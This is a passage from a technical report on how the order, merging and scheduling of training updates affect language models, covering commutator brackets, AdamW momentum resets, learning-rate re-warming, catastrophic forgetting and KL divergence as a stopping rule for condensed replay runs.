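Exchanging a block of twenty A steps with a block of twenty B steps takes 400 swaps of neighboring steps, because every A has to pass every B. Reversing each of twenty alternating pairs takes only twenty swaps. Each swap shifts the weight by 0.01 at first, and every later step shrinks that shift by a tenth. The formula in the last column leaves out this shrinking, so it fits short blocks but greatly overstates the effect of long ones.

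The data a model trains on last has the most influence. Starting from θ = 0.5, twenty steps on A and then twenty on B end at 0.886, close to B's best value, while the opposite order ends at 0.114. A reference run that alternates A and B ends at 0.526. Merging each pair of updates into a single step gives 0.500, which is fairly close, but sorting the same forty updates into two blocks, with A first, gives 0.886. In this example, grouping similar data approximates the reference run far worse than merging neighboring updates does.

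Smaller steps do not remove the effect of block order. Using η = 0.001 and 2,000 steps on each batch keeps the cumulative learning rate the same. Exchanging A and B in the alternating run then shifts the result by only about 0.0005, but exchanging the blocks still shifts it by about 0.75. In a direction with a tenth of the curvature, exchanging blocks of twenty steps at η = 0.1 would shift the result by only 0.03. Reordering therefore mainly affects the directions in which the model learns fastest.

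Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (*Commute Your Domains*, 2025) studied the same kind of example with many weights. Even if the two Hessians commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same matrix, the final weights depend on the order whenever the two losses are lowest at different weights. They then trained a small GPT-2 language model on equal amounts of English and Russian. Starting from several points in that run, they gave one language a larger share for 4,000 steps and then gave the other the same larger share for 4,000 more, so the total amount of each was unchanged. This changed the losses by between 0.004 and 0.035. They report that the model generally did better in the language with the larger share at the end, although the signs in their table of losses point the other way, perhaps because of swapped labels. The bracket correctly predicted the direction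 of the change at three of the four starting points, even though they trained with Adam.

Running a sequence of updates forward and then backward can cancel most of the order effect. Smith and colleagues showed that this removes the second-order part of the effect. In the one-weight model, the results of ABBA and BAAB differ by 0.0019, while those of ABAB and BABA differ by 0.018. This is useful when no particular order is right, but a condensed run has to reproduce a specific order, with the newest data last, and a symmetric schedule would weaken the influence of those data.

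That influence also makes training unstable. Near a minimum of the loss, ordinary training at a constant learning rate doesn't fully converge, because the last few batches keep moving the weights. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How Iteration Composition Influences Convergence and Stability in Deep Learning*, proved that the weights do converge to a single point there if the batches are applied in reverse order. Each new batch is then applied first, and all the older ones shrink its effect. The method takes too much compute for full training runs, but it shows that the order of the same steps can determine whether a run converges.

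### Predicting which order is better

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. But a program can compute the product H_B g_A directly, with roughly twice the computation of a gradient, so it can calculate the bracket without running either order. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (ICML 2026) used the bracket to predict which order of two data sources, A and B, gives the lower loss on a third dataset, E. The score is the inner product of the bracket with E's gradient. If it is negative, A should come first. Sweeney computed E's gradient at the point where the merged step would end, because both orders end close to it.

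Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on different categories of instructions, such as summarization. With one step per source, the score correctly predicted the better order in 471 of 480 cases (98.1%). In a second experiment with DPO, the preference training described earlier, it was correct in 352 of 356 cases (98.9%). When Sweeney took twenty steps on each source but still made the prediction from the starting weights, accuracy fell to 73.1% for instructions and 72.2% for DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. In 1,020 trials on another model, Llama-3.2-1B, with sources such as legal texts and computer code, accuracy was 93.0% at one step, 81.5% at twenty and 65.3% at fifty.

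The decline is unsurprising because the bracket at the starting weights describes only the first swap, and the gradients and Hessians change as the model moves. A simpler score favors ending with the source whose gradient direction is closest to that of E. It was right in 77.5% of single-step cases on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 93.6% for the bracket in the same test. Much of the order effect therefore comes from whether the most relevant data is last, and curvature explains a good part of the rest.

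The scores can also be combined to order more than two updates. With three sources, the predicted order was the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of trials. With 85 programming languages as sources, one step per language, and Python as the target, the predicted order did better than about 99% of 500 random ones. A laboratory could also use such scores to find updates that it can safely swap or group because their brackets are small. Sweeney suggests setting E to a loss that represents an ability worth protecting. A set of value tests could serve the same purpose, but the experiments include neither.

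These results have limits. For the language models, Sweeney trained only two kinds of weight matrices in the last layer, about 1 to 2% of all weights. Training the same matrices in eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B gave an accuracy of 80.9%. Both orders used the same batches, which removes the noise that different samples would add. The method also assumes plain gradient steps. With AdamW, where the order effect can be proportional to η instead of η², the same score performed close to chance. Getting the direction right also gives little information about the size of the effect. On Llama-3.2-1B, the two orders' losses differed on average by 0.0003 at η = 0.001 and 0.0024 at η = 0.003. Tripling the learning rate made the difference nearly eight times as large, close to the ninefold increase that η² implies.

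### How far the formula holds

A Taylor expansion is exact only for vanishingly small steps. In July 2026, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested how well it works at finite ones. They used language models with LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. For pairs of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review and answering yes-or-no questions, they took one step on each in both orders. They then divided the distance between the two end points by the distance the model had moved. To leading order, this ratio is

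ηκ, with κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

They treated order as important once the ratio reached 10%. The one-weight example, started from θ = 0, is exactly at that threshold, because swapping the two updates changes the result by 0.01, which is 10% of the 0.1 that the weight moved.

For the seven models whose Hessian calculations passed a check, the measured ratio was a median of 1.002 times the predicted one. In the middle of the range, 94% of the measurements were within 10% of the prediction. But the learning rate at which order became important varied from 0.000017 to 0.05. The median was about 0.00003 for Pythia-160M and 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B, and within a single model it could differ more than tenfold between task pairs. A laboratory therefore can't assume that order is harmless for every model below some fixed learning rate.

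Testing each update on its own can also miss the problem. In 15 of 41 combinations of model, task pair and random seed, order began to matter while the gradient still accurately predicted the effect of a single step. Training all the weights also made the models more sensitive. On three of the smaller models, κ was typically four times as large as with LoRA, and up to sixty times as large. This is a reason for caution in applying results from small subsets of weights to a system like Cursor's, which adjusts all of Composer's weights.

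The formula did much worse as a forecast. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculated the bracket from one sample of each task, took the training steps on a second sample and measured the losses on a third. The median cosine between the predicted and actual directions of the order effect was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the bracket and the steps used the same sample, the cosine was 0.999. Predicting no effect would have given smaller errors than the forecast from separate samples. The planned step size fell outside the permitted range in 73 of 120 cases, which makes the test less clean, but the forecast clearly failed in the remaining cases too.

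A laboratory replaying a stored stream can calculate the bracket from the actual batches, as in the matched test. The failed forecast is more of a problem if the laboratory wants to estimate from one week's data whether it can safely reorder next week's updates.

The bracket can also partly predict the order effect over much longer runs. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image classifiers with plain gradient steps, first on one task and then for roughly 370 to 470 steps on another. When the network had learned the first task well, the bracket's average length during the first twenty steps of the second task had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.83 with the final order effect on the first task's loss, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the runs. When the network had only half learned the first task, with 78% accuracy, the correlation was between 0.03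 and 0.29. The first task's gradient was still large in that network, so training on the second task could raise the first task's loss by moving the weights up its slope, an effect the bracket does not measure. The bracket could be a similarly poor predictor for a model partway through learning something from its users.

### Traces of order in the finished model

The order of two updates can be detectable in the weights afterward. In a follow-up from September 2026, *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney took one plain gradient step on each of two sources, A and B, in both orders. To find out which of the two resulting models had trained on A first, he subtracted one model's weights from the other's and checked whether the difference pointed along the bracket or against it. The check was right in 66 of 72 cases (92%) across four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, but it requires both resulting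 models and knowledge of both sources. With only one of the resulting models, it did no better than chance on three of the four language models.

Sweeney also calculated how much each token in the vocabulary contributes to the predicted difference in loss. On three models, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total absolute contribution. Random changes to the weights can look just as concentrated, so an intervention provides better evidence. On Qwen-3-4B, giving less weight in training to the ten tokens with the largest predicted contributions reduced the difference by a median of 32%. Doing the same with equally common tokens whose predicted contributions were near zero reduced it by 0.2%. An order effect concentrated on so few tokens could easily go unnoticed in an average loss, as could a lost refusal.

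The bracket can sometimes be used to correct for the order of two updates. After DPO steps in the order A, B, subtracting η² times the bracket from the weights closed a median of 77% of the gap in held-out loss between that model and one trained in the order B, A. The correction used the same batches as the training steps. For supervised fine-tuning, the results of a single such correction varied between pairs of sources.

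Further training shrinks the difference between the two models along the bracket. In 20 runs on Qwen-3-4B, both finished models then took the same sixteen steps on a third source. In the 18 runs where the difference initially pointed along the bracket, the median share remaining in that direction was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. The difference fades more slowly in the one-weight model, with 19% left after sixteen steps. If this fading is typical, a laboratory can reorder early updates more freely than late ones. But Sweeney tracked only the difference along the original bracket, and the two models may have stayed apart, or moved farther apart, in other directions.

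## Optimizer memory, restarts and learning-rate schedules

The bracket applies to plain gradient steps, which depend only on the current weights and batch. AdamW's steps also depend on earlier batches, through the running averages in its optimizer state, so the order of the batches matters more. The boundaries between update cycles can also change the result, because some training programs save these averages with the model and others reset them at the start of each cycle.

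### What AdamW keeps between steps

AdamW's two running averages, m and v, take up twice as much space as the weights themselves. With g for the current gradient and s for the step counter, a full step, including the corrections that the earlier formula for Adam left out, is

m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g²

s ← s + 1

θ ← θ − η × [ m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λθ ], where m̂ = m/(1−β₁ˢ) and v̂ = v/(1−β₂ˢ)

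The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing them by 1−β₁ˢ and 1−β₂ˢ corrects this and is called *bias correction*. With β₁ = 0.9, m is only 0.1g after the first step, and dividing by 1−0.9 restores it to g. By step 100 the correction to m is negligible.

The survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the half-life of a gradient's share in a running average as log 0.5/log β steps. The half-life is 6.6 steps for the gradient average m with β₁ = 0.9, and 693 steps for the squared-gradient average v with β₂ = 0.999. If an update cycle has 16 steps, m mostly reflects the current cycle, but v has a half-life of 43 cycles, which is nine days if each cycle lasts five hours.

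### An order effect proportional to η

Sweeney (2026) proved in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that optimizer memory generally makes the order effect proportional to the learning rate η instead of η², because a gradient near the end of a window has had less time to act. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient contributes 10% of its full effect to the step at which it arrives, 9% to the next step, 8.1% to the one after, and a total fraction of 1−0.9ⁿ over n steps. By the end of a window of K = 16 steps, the first gradient has therefore contributed 81.5% of its full effect and the last has contributed 10%.

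Ignoring Adam's division by √v̂, swapping the first batch, A, with the last, B, changes the result by 0.715η(g_A − g_B). With plain steps, every gradient has a weight of 1 regardless of its position, so this term cancels, leaving only the bracket. In the one-weight example from the last section, the two gradients differ by 1. At η = 0.001, swapping the first and last batches shifts the weight by about 0.0007 with momentum. With plain steps, the same exchange takes at most 29 swaps of neighboring batches, each of which shifts the weight by 0.000001, so the total shift is at most 0.00003.

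To test the theory, Sweeney trained LoRA adapters on Pythia-1B, a small language model, and saved the weights and optimizer state at one point. He then replayed the same 16 steps' worth of data from that point in different orders and at different learning rates, with every calculation reproducible to the last bit. The variance of the results across orders grew with the learning rate η as η^1.83 for AdamW, η^2.00 for momentum with a fixed β, and η^4.00 for SGD. Variance is the square of the typical difference, so the order effect is roughly proportional to η for AdamW and momentum, and to η² for SGD.

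Momentum alone produces the larger effect, so Adam's per-weight scaling can't be the cause. A control experiment suggests that the cause is the fixed number of steps the memory covers. Sweeney set β = e^(−aη), where a is constant, so that halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps over which a gradient fades. The memory then covers a fixed amount of cumulative learning rate. With this *matched clock*, the average effect of swapping two blocks scaled as η^1.96, almost the same as for SGD, compared with η^0.998 for momentum with a fixed β. The stochastic differential equations behind Adam's scaling rule match the clock by construction, so they leave out the larger effect.

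The weights also predict which orders give higher or lower results. Across 64 orders of the same data, predicted and measured results had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.98 in four tests with AdamW, although the measured differences were only about 62 to 80% of the predicted size. The effect of order may be small in absolute terms. When Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps at η = 0.0001, the standard deviation of held-out loss across shuffles was about 0.0017.

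### Resetting the optimizer at every cycle

If the momentum buffer m is reset after the window, the lower weight of late gradients is permanent, because the rest of their effect is lost. If the next cycle keeps m, the remaining 90% of the last gradient's effect is applied during that cycle, and only the last twenty or so batches of the whole stream fall well short of their full effect.

Suppose each cycle takes 16 steps with *normalized momentum*, which moves the weights by −ηm without dividing by √v̂ or correcting for bias, and the program clears m at the start of every cycle. The 16 gradients contribute to the cycle's movement with weights that fall from 0.815 for the first to 0.100 for the last and add up to 8.7. If the gradient is constant, each cycle loses 7.3 of its 16 steps' worth of movement, so ten cycles lose 73 of 160, or 46%. A single run of 160 steps loses only 9, or under 6%.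 A condensed run that joins the ten cycles and drops the resets therefore moves the model 1.74 times as far as the reference run, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps.

AdamW's bias correction turns this loss into a reweighting. After a full reset, the step counter restarts from zero, so the early steps divide m by a small number and become larger. The weights then add up to 16 but are very uneven. The table gives them for several positions in the cycle, assuming gradient sizes stay about the same, so that √v̂ is constant.

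| Treatment at the start of each cycle | Batch 1 | Batch 4 | Batch 8 | Batch 12 | Batch 16 | Sum of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m carried over (counting its effect in later cycles) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Reset, no bias correction | 0.815 | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.410 | 0.100 | 8.7 |
| Reset, bias correction | 2.806 | 1.417 | 0.906 | 0.537 | 0.123 | 16 |
| Reset, bias correction, four-step warm-up | 1.744 | 1.417 | 0.906 | 0.537 | 0.123 | 14.5 |

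In the third row, the first four batches account for 49% of the cycle's movement and the last four for 7%. If the program shuffles each cycle's data, this imbalance mainly adds noise, and the cycle is about as noisy as one that averages 11 equally weighted batches. But if it trains on the data in the order they arrived, the model learns much more from the first hour of every cycle than from the last. Sweeney calculated that, under some assumptions about how later training damps these effects, they grow with the square root of the number of cycles if each cycle has its own random order, and in direct proportion to that number if the same kind of data always comes first. After 100 cycles, the total effect would be 10 times that of one cycle with random ordering and 100 times with the same ordering.

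Resets make whole cycles harder to merge but safer to reorder. A cycle that starts from a reset depends only on its starting weights and its own data, so swapping two whole cycles with the same learning rates again has an effect proportional to η².

When gradients are noisy, a full reset also makes the first step more than four times the usual size. On that step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so AdamW moves every weight by the full η, however small its gradient. In an ongoing run, the averaging in m cancels most of the noise, so a typical step is only about 0.23η.

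A partial reset can be worse. If a program clears m and v but keeps a high step count, the bias correction has almost no effect. With β₂ = 0.999, the first step is then 3.2η, and if the gradients agree, the steps grow to about 6.5η by the tenth update. Clearing only the step count instead shrinks the steps to about 15% of their normal size within a dozen updates, and they are still at 31% after a hundred. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) recommends clearing only the count for reinforcement learning, where the data change as the model does. This limits the oversized steps that follow a sudden rise in gradient size and otherwise acts like a brief reduction in the learning rate.

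Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, measured the effect of resetting momentum between batches when training image classifiers. They trained two versions of a model for a few steps on the same images, distorted differently for each version, and then trained both on an identical second batch. They compared the two versions' predictions on 2,000 held-out images before and after the second batch. With momentum carried over, the second batch significantly widened the gap in 35 of 50 setups and narrowed it in 12. With a reset, it widened the gap in 22 and narrowed it in 25. The reset reversed the direction of the change in 14 setups. With a reset, the difference between training on A then B and training on B then A also usually grew more slowly as the number of steps increased. The models trained for at most six steps per batch, so the results give little evidence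 about how long the difference lasts.

Several results suggest that a single reset has little lasting effect. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found no lasting difference between keeping and dropping the optimizer state over 40 billion tokens. However, that is nearly 18,000 steps at their batch size, so one reset is a much smaller disturbance than a reset every 16 steps. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) assembled small networks from the weights of two training runs, and its main results were the same whether training continued with empty optimizer averages, the network's own or those of the other run.

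Researchers also disagree about which policy trains better models. *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions* (2024) argues for keeping v across tasks, and reports that the public code for several continual-learning methods keeps the weights but resets the optimizer at each new task. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), a game-playing agent did best when both m and v were cleared at every iteration, and clearing only m did not help. A laboratory doing a condensed run only needs to know what the deployed system did, so it doesn't have to settle this disagreement.

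### Warm-up, decay and re-warming

Restarts often change the learning rate as well. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (October 2026) compared training branches that started from one checkpoint with either a fresh or the saved AdamW state. The branches with the saved state did worse over 2,500 steps. But they also continued the old learning-rate schedule, while the fresh branches began a new one, so either difference could explain the result.

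A *warm-up* raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and *decay* lowers it later, often along a cosine curve. *Re-warming* means raising it again when new data arrive. A short warm-up shrinks the large first steps after a reset. In the last row of the table, the learning rate rises in four equal steps, which cuts the first batch's weight from 2.8 to 1.7. This warm-up also loses 1.5 gradient-steps per cycle, or 15 of 160 over ten cycles, while a single long run would lose 1.5 in total. If the rate also decays linearly to zero within each cycle, the learning rates in that cycle add up to about half of what a constant rate would give.

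A learning-rate schedule makes batch order matter even when the optimizer has no memory. A batch used when the learning rate is a tenth of its peak moves the weights a tenth as far as it would at the peak, so swapping it with a batch from the peak changes the result in proportion to η. It makes sense to choose the data order and the schedule together, as *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) argues.

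Most of the evidence on re-warming comes from continual pretraining, in which a developer keeps training a language model on large amounts of new text. In early experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues first trained a model with 405 million weights on the Pile, a collection of English text, with a learning rate that decayed to a tenth of its peak. When they continued training on the Pile and re-warmed to the old peak, the loss rose by up to 0.1 before it came down. With twice the old peak, it rose by up to 0.2. Because the data had not changed, the re-warming itself caused these increases. When they switched to a newer English collection, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.35 and 0.45 under the same two schedules.

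They still recommended re-warming a model whose learning rate had already decayed, because a re-warmed model learned the new data better than one kept at the low rate. Higher peak rates increased both learning and forgetting. Starting at the peak without warm-up caused a brief spike in the loss, but after 50 billion tokens the length of the warm-up no longer mattered. A five-hour update cycle ends long before that, so users could be talking to the model during the spike.

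Later studies tested schedules that warm up only once and hold the learning rate constant through all later datasets, lowering it only to finish a version for release. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared this with repeated cosine cycles on a language model trained on web text, computer code and German in turn. The constant schedule caused less forgetting of the earlier data, but the model learned the code slightly less well. In a similar test, an image model was trained in turn on objects, places and satellite photographs, with a small share of old data mixed in. Its final accuracy on the objects was 57.5% with the constant schedule and 54.4% with repeated cycles.

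Of these studies, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a long update stream. It updated a model with 3 billion weights 113 times, once for each month of new web text. When the learning rate was re-warmed to the same peak every month, the model fit the current month well but forgot much of the older text after a few years of updates. Lowering the peak from month to month reduced the forgetting but made the fit to the current month somewhat worse. A condensed run that replaced those 113 updates with five would re-warm only five times, and would probably forget less than the stream it was meant to reproduce.

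A learning-rate schedule that reduces forgetting can also reduce learning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (October 2026) compared three schedules on image classifiers. The schedule that decayed the learning rate continuously across all tasks kept forgetting close to zero but gave the lowest overall accuracy.

By 2026 several developers had adopted schedules without repeated re-warming. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with one warm-up of 2,000 steps followed by a constant learning rate. Whenever the team needed a finished model, it copied the training state and decayed the rate to zero on the copy while the main run continued. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports a similar method in which the decay starts with the saved optimizer state. The best starting point was earlier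 than the latest one available, because search results had begun to get worse late in the constant phase. *Thomson* (2026) describes a rate that falls with the square root of the number of steps, which allows a longer run without a jump, and *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) combines open-ended schedules with averaging the weights over time. All these studies evaluated the schedules by loss or task performance, not by the model's values.

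Weight decay also accumulates over a stream. AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, regardless of the data, so the total shrinkage is roughly λ times the cumulative learning rate. With 870 cycles of 16 steps, η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the weights shrink by 1.4%. A 33-fold merge under the square-root rule lowers the cumulative learning rate, so the weights shrink by only 0.24% unless the laboratory also multiplies λ by √33. The difference may not matter much. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing the weight decay had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss, but it tested single fine-tuning runs rather than hundreds of cycles.

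### What a condensed run has to copy

To replay every step exactly, a laboratory needs m, v and s as well as the weights, and a record of every learning rate and reset. If it merges steps, it cannot copy all of this, so it has to make some deliberate adjustments.

The scaling rules for Adam adjust the decay settings for merged steps, but momentum resets need a separate adjustment. If the reference run resets momentum every 16 steps without bias correction and the condensed run does not, the condensed run needs a learning rate about 0.57 times as high to cover the same distance. With bias correction, the resets weight the batches unevenly, which no single learning rate can reproduce. A laboratory that merges a whole 16-step cycle into one step could weight the batches the same way, giving the first batch 17.5% of the average and the last 0.8%, instead of 6.25% each. This follows from the arithmetic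 for small steps, but none of the experiments above tested it.

Some condensing methods move the weights only part of the way toward a new version, and the optimizer state then has to move with them. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives a rule for AdamW that interpolates m, the square root of v and the step counter in the same proportion as the weights.

The starting weights also matter. If a developer decays the learning rate only on a copy of the model, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, the public uses that copy while the updates continue from the main run. A laboratory that starts its condensed run from the released weights is then using a model that the stream of updates was never applied to. If it also re-warms the learning rate, it adds a disturbance that the reference run never had.

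## Forgetting when data are grouped or sorted

In the earlier one-weight example, twenty steps on A followed by twenty on B left the weight close to B's best value. Large models behave similarly when trained on long sequences of *tasks*, a loose term that can mean different subjects, groups of users or months of feedback.

Suppose a model has learned task A so well that A's gradient g_A is close to zero. It then takes k small steps on task B alone. If B's gradient g_B stays about the same during those steps, A's loss changes by approximately

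−kη⟨g_A, g_B⟩ + ½(kη)² g_Bᵀ H_A g_B

The first term is close to zero because g_A is. The second depends on how sharply A's loss curves in the direction of B's gradient, and it grows with the square of k. Ten steps on B therefore raise A's loss about a hundred times as much as one step. Training on B's data does nothing to counter the rise, which leads to catastrophic forgetting if it continues long enough.

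If every batch mixes A and B, A's gradient returns as soon as A's loss rises and pushes the weights back in the same step. If single steps on A and B alternate, each step on A repairs some of the damage before it builds up. During a long block of B, nothing repairs the damage until the block ends.

The formula depends on k and η only through their product, so merging ten steps on B into one step at ten times the learning rate causes about the same forgetting. Merging steps across the boundary between A and B, however, turns grouped data into mixed data and removes forgetting that the reference run would have had.

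### When one solution fits every task

The approximation holds only for short blocks. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives exact results for long blocks in a simple case, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The model has more weights than any task has examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. The paper assumes that at least one setting, w*, fits all the tasks at once. The model trains on each task until its loss on that task reaches zero, then moves to the next.

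Gradient descent then stops at the nearest perfect solution to the current task, which gives

w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*)

where w_t is the weights after the t-th task and P_t is a projection, which drops a perpendicular onto that task's set of solutions. With two tasks and two weights, the solutions form two lines that cross at w*, and training jumps back and forth between them. No jump takes the weights farther from w*. But each jump to B's line leaves A's line, so the loss on A rises again.

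Evron and colleagues measured forgetting as the average loss on all tasks seen so far, scaled so that an untrained model scores at most 1. For two alternating tasks whose lines meet at an angle θ, the worst possible forgetting after k blocks of training is ½(cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ.

| Angle between the tasks | Each task once (k = 2) | Each task ten times (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° (similar) | 0.015 | 0.008 |
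| 45° | 0.125 | less than 0.000001 |
| 80° (nearly unrelated) | 0.015 | less than 0.000001 |

Moderately similar tasks interfere most after one round, but very similar tasks interfere most when the rounds are repeated, because each jump between two nearly parallel lines brings the weights only slightly closer to w*.

A single pass through many tasks can cause far more forgetting. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which forgetting comes arbitrarily close to 1, meaning the model loses almost everything it learned. In these sequences, each task resembles the one before it and most tasks resemble the first, but the last is almost unrelated to them. A product whose users slowly change could produce a similar sequence.

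Repeating the tasks prevents this. If T tasks recur in a fixed cycle, forgetting after k blocks is at most about T²/√k, though with twelve tasks this bound is uninformative until k exceeds 20,000. If each task is chosen at random, the bound has no factor of T² but depends on the number of weights, which makes it useless for a large model. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence and proved that random order is enough even if every task appears only once, with forgetting bounded by a constant times 1/T^(1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many tasks. Their proof treats a whole block of training as a single step of SGD on a modified loss, so a long block is equivalent to one very large step, however small the individual steps were.

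A laboratory that shuffles six months of logs will therefore probably see less forgetting than training in the original order produced. But these theorems assume that the tasks don't contradict each other. If users in March reward blunt answers and users in April reward flattery in the same situations, no single set of weights w* fits both, and the order may determine which behavior the model keeps.

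When a language model trains on documents in a fixed cycle, it can also start to recover a forgotten document before seeing it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, taking ten gradient steps on each and repeating the same sequence five times. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came around again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When they shuffled the articles in each round, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

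The recovery was stronger in larger models, and also when Yang and colleagues divided the same total update among more, smaller steps. Their early evidence suggests that the model comes to represent neighboring articles more similarly, so training on one helps with the next. User traffic also has daily and weekly cycles, and merging a week of updates into one step would remove any such effect. But users never send exactly the same messages every week, and the recovery was weaker when the researchers varied the text between rounds.

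### Distance from the starting model

Nobody can measure the angle between a new task and everything a language model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a predictor of forgetting that needs only the new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and they trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

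The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings. They tested the language models on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, truthfulness and coding, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, the models' older abilities hardly changed as they improved on the new task. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their older abilities, especially when the new task was mathematics.

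The best predictor of the loss was the *KL divergence* between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π. For a prompt x with possible answers y, it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)]

averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model neglects answers that the starting model gave often.

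Shenfeld and colleagues tested this law most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits, now accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so that many different labelings were perfect solutions. They then measured how well it still recognized clothing. A single quadratic curve in the KL divergence fitted both training methods and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the fit explained 71%, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

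Other measures predicted forgetting less well on the digits. KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), had an R² of 0.93, but measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in the network's internal activations reached 0.52 to 0.55. Two runs can therefore end equally far from the starting weights and forget very different amounts.

Rounding can also make weight changes misleading. Reinforcement learning seemed to change only a few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which very small changes to a weight are lost to rounding. In 32-bit format, the updates changed weights throughout the network, and performance was the same. A stream of updates to weights stored in bfloat16 could therefore lose many small changes that one merged update would keep.

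To test whether KL divergence mattered more than the training method, researchers found the perfect labeling closest to the starting network and trained on it with supervised learning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Of four methods compared on the chemistry task, the two that trained on the model's own answers moved the model less in KL than the two that used outside answers, whether or not a method also penalized wrong answers.

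This is because reinforcement learning makes answers the model already gives more or less likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would almost never give. For success-or-failure rewards and a simplified class of models, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They measured closeness in that proof by KL(π‖π₀), the reverse of the divergence in their forgetting law.

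Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduce forgetting. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to follow detailed instructions, it lost 27.8 points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and 3.4 with reinforcement learning. But the link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker, with a correlation of 0.52 across two smaller models, three methods and three tasks. Squaring that gives 0.27, the share of variation that a straight line would explain. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 above, which came from a curve.

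Some of the weakness may come from pooling the tasks, since KL values on an arithmetic game were 17 to 300 times those on general knowledge questions. But the law also failed within single tasks. On the instruction-following task, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 52.4 and lost 6.9 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers. After training on a larger model's answers, it had a KL of 61.1 and lost 26.2 points. On general knowledge questions, the run with the larger KL forgot less. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so some of these differences may be noise.

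Forgetting also depended on how often the training answers were refreshed. Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of every pass through the data prevented most of it. A condensed run with fewer refreshes could therefore cause more forgetting than the stream of small updates, even if both move the weights equally far.

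### Equal KL as a matching rule

A laboratory could use KL divergence to decide when to stop a condensed run. It would measure the deployed model's divergence from the starting model on the stream's own prompts, then stop the condensed run when it reaches the same divergence. This would correct for mistakes in the learning-rate rules and requires no data from older tasks.

KL measures how far a fine-tuned model has moved from the starting model, but not in which direction. Suppose the starting model tells a user an unwelcome truth half the time, one fine-tuned model does so 80% of the time, and another 20%. If we count only whether the model tells the truth, both fine-tuned models have a KL of 0.22 from the starting model, even though their values have moved in opposite directions.

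Like an average loss, an average KL can barely change when a model stops refusing a dangerous prompt. If the chance of refusal falls from 99% to 1% on one dangerous prompt in a thousand, the average KL rises by only about 0.0045. The smallest KL Chen and colleagues measured for any of their fine-tuned models was 0.4.

The target must also come from the end of the stream, because the KL divergences of separate updates do not always add up. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance. Ten equal updates produce about 100 times the KL of one update if they point in the same direction, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated. A log of each update's KL therefore doesn't show how far the model has moved in total.

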